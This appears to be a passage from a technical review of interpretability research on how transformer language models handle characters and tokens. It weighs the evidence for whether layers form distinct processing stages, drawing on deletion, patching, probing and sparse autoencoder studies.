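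In a sample of 100 steps, the model accepted an average of 3.05 of the six bytes the second head proposed, and all six in 15% of steps. The vector must therefore often narrow down several upcoming letters at once.

In the main experiments, the model accepted a byte if the second head gave it a probability of at least 90%, which didn't guarantee that the byte was correct. A rival design with an independent output network for each byte had more of its bytes accepted, but Owodunni and colleagues found that its confident predictions were often wrong. In a stricter test, the first head checked the second head's proposals, using the letters already written. With three proposals at a time, it confirmed 74 to 81% of them on four tasks and 51% on a fifth.

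Even if these predictions are confirmed, the vector may not store the letters separately, because the second head has two transformer layers of its own that could have learned to turn a segment's identity into its spelling. A stronger test would be to train a simple probe for each letter on the vector, then change the vector along one letter's direction and check whether only that letter changes in the output.

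### What carries over to token-based models

The hierarchical transformer shows that a network can write fluent text by predicting a word-level vector and then spelling it out, but token-based models may work differently. In the hierarchical design, information about earlier words can reach the decoder only through the backbone. In a token-based model, the residual stream lets information bypass any layer, so an attention head can read a letter from a word's vector and raise that letter's score without a later letter stage. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that late layers act like a character-level model, which would make them similar to a decoder, but this behaviour would be learned in training rather than enforced by the design.

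Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 into a byte-level model called Bolmo. They first froze Olmo 3's layers and trained a small byte encoder to produce vectors that had the same effect, four layers later, as the original token embeddings. They also trained a small decoder to give each token the same probability as before, one byte at a time, and then trained the whole model together. The first stage, with the layers frozen, worked well enough to show that layers trained on tokens can serve as the middle of a hierarchical model. But the encoder also received the old token embeddings as input, so it didn't have to build every vector from letters alone. Bolmo also adds the byte vectors back in before its decoder, so letter information can bypass the middle layers in this model too.

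Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, compared with 56.9% for the original Olmo 3. Edman and Fraser report 72.9% for the equivalent token-based model, so much of the gain seems to come from extra training that included character tasks.

The finding about byte-level attention applies to models in which every letter has its own position. A word read as one token has no separate positions for its letters, so more attention layers wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. The heads may work well once the letters are separate. Edman and Fraser cite earlier tests in which token-based models scored nearly 100% on character tasks in Amharic after a few examples, despite almost no Amharic in their training data. They suggest this is because tokenizers rarely merge Amharic characters, so the models work on bytes.

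## Whether the layers form distinct stages

Hierarchical models are designed to go from letters to words and back to letters. Many researchers think ordinary language models learn a similar order, in which early layers join tokens into words, middle layers work with those words in context, and late layers turn the result back into tokens.

In a 2022 study, Elhage and colleagues described early neurons that respond to split words such as "Libert" + "arian", and late neurons that seemed to do the reverse, which they called retokenization. Kamoda and colleagues trace the term "detokenization" to this study.

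### What would count as a stage

Three conditions separate a stage from a layer where something merely becomes easy to measure:

1. **Order.** One step is mostly complete at a lower depth than the next.
2. **Dependence.** The later step uses the result of the earlier one, so spoiling the earlier result spoils the later one.
3. **Recurrence.** The same order appears in models of different sizes and families.

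Probes and layer-by-layer curves can show the order in which steps occur but not whether a later step depends on an earlier one, because two unrelated processes can peak at different depths. Patching and ablation can show dependence, but only if researchers measure the effect on the later step. A drop in the model's final accuracy isn't enough, because each layer's output also reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream. Deleting a layer can therefore lower accuracy even if no later layer uses its output.

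### The four-stage hypothesis

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) proposes four stages, based on a study of 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | A probe for word meaning is most accurate mid-network, while the logit lens is still uncertain |
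| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Rule out unsuitable candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common than promoting ones in the last few layers |

The test of the first stage compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that didn't. In head 2.5 of Pythia 2.8B, the word's last token attended most to its first token, a pattern missing from the other sequences. The test of the second stage used a probe to classify whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences.

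Promoting and suppressing neurons were identified by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. Promoting neurons were most common at about 85% of the network's depth. Like the logit lens, this method misses indirect effects, so the number of these neurons at each depth may show where layers start writing in the output's format rather than where they start choosing the token.

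In one experiment that supports sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. The final prediction became more certain if the block came from the second half of the network.

They also warn that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages can occur in the same layer. Their curves are averages, so individual tokens may deviate from them.

### Deleting and swapping layers

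The hypothesis came from experiments on eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, letting the residual stream skip it, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

The first layer was an exception in every model because deleting or swapping it left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, though not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found in a deletion test that only the first layer was crucial.

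A first-layer head in GPT-2 Small already matches the pieces of split words, so the first layer can't depend strictly on the current token alone. Lad and colleagues treat it as if it did, as an extension of the embedding. But they are right that the layer does more than join words, so the damage from deleting it is poor evidence for detokenization.

The first layer also helps predict the next token from the current one alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for a small set of weights that could make this prediction with all other weights outside the embeddings and normalisation set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to follow the statistics of token pairs closely (r = 0.96). The first MLP contained the largest share of these weights, and removing the set from the full model made its predictions much worse. Deleting the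 first layer therefore removes much of the model's most basic predictive ability.

Swapping neighbouring layers also reveals little about the order of the stages. Each swap moves a layer by only one place, so most swaps stay within a stage. The models' tolerance of these swaps is consistent with stages whose layers work in parallel, but also with a network that has no stages. Moving a block of early layers past a block of middle layers would be a better test.

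Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence between layers directly. They skipped one layer and calculated how much this changed what each later layer $l$ added to the residual stream:

$$\text{change}_l = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same vector in the run with the skipped layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the prediction about as much. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier positions barely changed later positions.

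Layers in the first half build on one another, while those in the second half mostly adjust the current prediction independently of each other. This supports the idea that middle steps depend on early ones, but it counts against a strict chain from prediction ensembling to sharpening, because both happen mainly in the second half. The main tests used only ten maths problems, and they measured how much a layer's output changed, not what information it lost.

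### Turning a word back into its first token

Retokenization is the late conversion of a word or idea into the token that the model has to output next. The 2022 study illustrated it with "stragglers", split into "st" + "rag" + "glers". A neuron in the last layer was active at "st" and raised the score of "rag". Only normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so the neuron's weights are good evidence of what it promotes. But they don't show that the model first formed a vector for "stragglers". The neuron might simply complete a familiar sequence, and it supplies the second piece of the word, not the first.

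Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that a model switches late from representing ideas to predicting the next token. The researchers built a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a vector in a middle layer affects the scores of tokens at the current and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While the model counted, the lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "halfway" highly through the middle layers. In the last few layers, it ranked the predicted next token highest instead.

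The lens gives one score per vocabulary entry, so it can't show a multi-token word as a unit. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore tracks, layer by layer, how often the first token of a multi-token concept is among the lens's top ten. This is close to a direct measure of retokenization, but according to the paper, the first token is only a clue to the whole concept. Many words begin with "st", for example, so finding that token in the top ten doesn't identify the word.

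The patching experiments on multiple choice and translation provide better evidence of dependence, because changing an intermediate result (the position of the chosen option or the identity of the word) changed the model's output token.

Predicting most next tokens may not require such a step. The Anthropic researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay the ideas their lens detects. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. Yet the model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect was much greater when the model had to report an idea the researchers had inserted into its vectors, with its success rate falling from 54% to 9%.

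Some of the conversion also starts early. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a separate lens for each layer of eight models. In the earliest layers, these lenses ranked the final token first at about 20% of positions, while the ordinary logit lens almost never did so until late in the network. Part of that 20% probably reflects common token pairs, which a trained lens can learn. Even so, candidates for the next token are present while the model is still joining words. The late layers partly change the format, moving the winning candidate into a direction that the unembedding matrix reads.

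### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small write. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of each layer's heads, then calculated each head's share of every feature:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

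where $d_{i,k}$ is the part of feature $i$'s direction that lies in head $k$'s output. They then inspected the ten features with the highest share for each head.

| Layers | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens, fragments of names |
| 4 to 9 | Grammatical and semantic concepts, such as groups of related verbs or phrases about reasoning |
| 10 and 11 | Some complex concepts, then mainly grammatical adjustments and completions of token pairs in the last layer |

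This rise and fall in abstraction fits the sequence of words, ideas and tokens. It is evidence only of the order, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of what counts as abstract. That judgment was harder in some layers than others. In samples of 30 features per layer, they could interpret 97% in layer 0 but only 60% in layer 8 and 63% in layer 11.

The survey also shows why a layer rarely has a single function. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so about 90% of the heads seem to do at least two things. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it harmed each task more than ablating any other head in its layer did.

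### Do the same stages recur?

Lad and colleagues found broadly similar curves in five model families, but other measurements divide the network differently.

| Study | Measurement | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Attention, probes and types of neuron | Four, with approximate boundaries |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions that carry the prediction | Three, covering about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers |
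| *Verbalizable Representations* | Ideas that the Jacobian lens can read | Three: roughly the first third, a middle band and the last few layers |
| Csordás and colleagues | Effect of skipping a layer on later layers | Two halves |

Some of these numbers follow from the method. Lombardo and colleagues looked for one breakpoint in each half of the network, so they could find only three phases. Their curves fit well to a simple rise, plateau and fall, but that shape doesn't require sharp boundaries.

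One experiment did find a sharp change. The Anthropic researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. In Sonnet 4.5's early layers, the vector at that position changed smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38, where the middle band begins, it stayed close to one country's vector or the other's and switched abruptly between them. All the names were single tokens, so this shows the model selecting a meaning rather than combining subword tokens into a word.

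Studies also disagree about how the stages stretch in deeper models. Lombardo and colleagues found that extra layers mostly lengthen the middle phase, while the first and last phases stay nearly the same length. Csordás and colleagues mapped the layers of a smaller Qwen model onto those of a larger one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if every step had stretched equally. Busigin and Pinter found that the depth at which models join words depends more on position encoding than on model size. A boundary between stages may therefore lie at different relative depths in different models.

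There are signs of a similar sequence outside language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) matches the four stages to the layers of models that make predictions from tables of data. But the paper started from the stages and drew an analogy, so this isn't an independent discovery.

### How the order could arise in training

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) reproduced an encode-then-decode order in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Those expand in the same way, through three levels in total, and the last level is the visible sentence. The model has to predict the sentence's final symbol.

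The difficulty is that the last three visible symbols may form one group or belong to two, much as the "d" after "advance" may end that word or begin another. Parley calculated how much this ambiguity costs a model that uses only the two symbols before the missing one:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

Here $v$ is the number of symbols at each level and $f$ is the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows. With $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$, the loss is about 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21. The models' loss was close to this value early in training and fell to about 0.69 once they could recognise the second-to-last group, which shows where the last group starts.

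The best method for predicting a missing symbol works up from the visible symbols to the groups they could form, then down from the whole sentence to the missing symbol. The trained models seemed to approximate this method. In models with 6 and 12 layers, probes could decode the most abstract of the tested hidden symbols from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction.

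When every symbol expanded into exactly three symbols, this order didn't appear. Instead, a three-layer model used one more level of the grammar at each layer. This suggests that the order comes from having to resolve ambiguous groupings and isn't built into transformers. However, the comparison also changed the number of layers, and Parley couldn't get a three-layer model to master the ambiguous version. The data are synthetic, with only eight symbols per level, and the evidence for the order comes from probes. The experiment shows how such an order could arise, but it doesn't establish that real models acquire theirs this way.

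### Stages or parallel routes?

The main rival explanation is that components work in parallel and the depth curves average over them. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, information can reach the output by many routes, some of which pass through only a few layers. A common whole word might need almost no joining, while a rare word split into pieces might need several layers. Averaged over a million tokens, the curves could show joining early and prediction late even if few tokens went through all four stages.

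Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Removing a single layer usually does little damage, most attention heads in GPT-2 Small perform several functions, and predictions begin to form in the first layer. Csordás and colleagues also expected that if models solve problems step by step, harder problems would use more of the network's depth, but they found no sign of this.

Defenders of stages can reply that work within a stage can happen in parallel even if the stages themselves occur in order. They can also point to experiments that follow particular words instead of averaging over all text. Busigin and Pinter's patching supports a fixed order for split words, with attention acting before the MLPs. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention within words, word recovery fell even if the block covered only the first five layers, so later layers didn't fully make up for the loss.

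This reply is convincing for joining words, where researchers have shown both order and dependence. It is weaker for the later stages, where causal evidence comes from a few tasks and the boundaries vary with the measurement. High average accuracy after a deletion doesn't settle the question, because many next tokens are easy to predict and may not need every stage.

A more informative test would be to delete each layer in turn and compare the damage when the same words are presented whole and when they are split into pieces. If the pieces are joined in a distinct early stage, deleting the layers just after the first should harm the split words more, and deleting later layers should harm both about equally. If joining happens in parallel throughout the network, the extra harm to split words should be spread across many layers.
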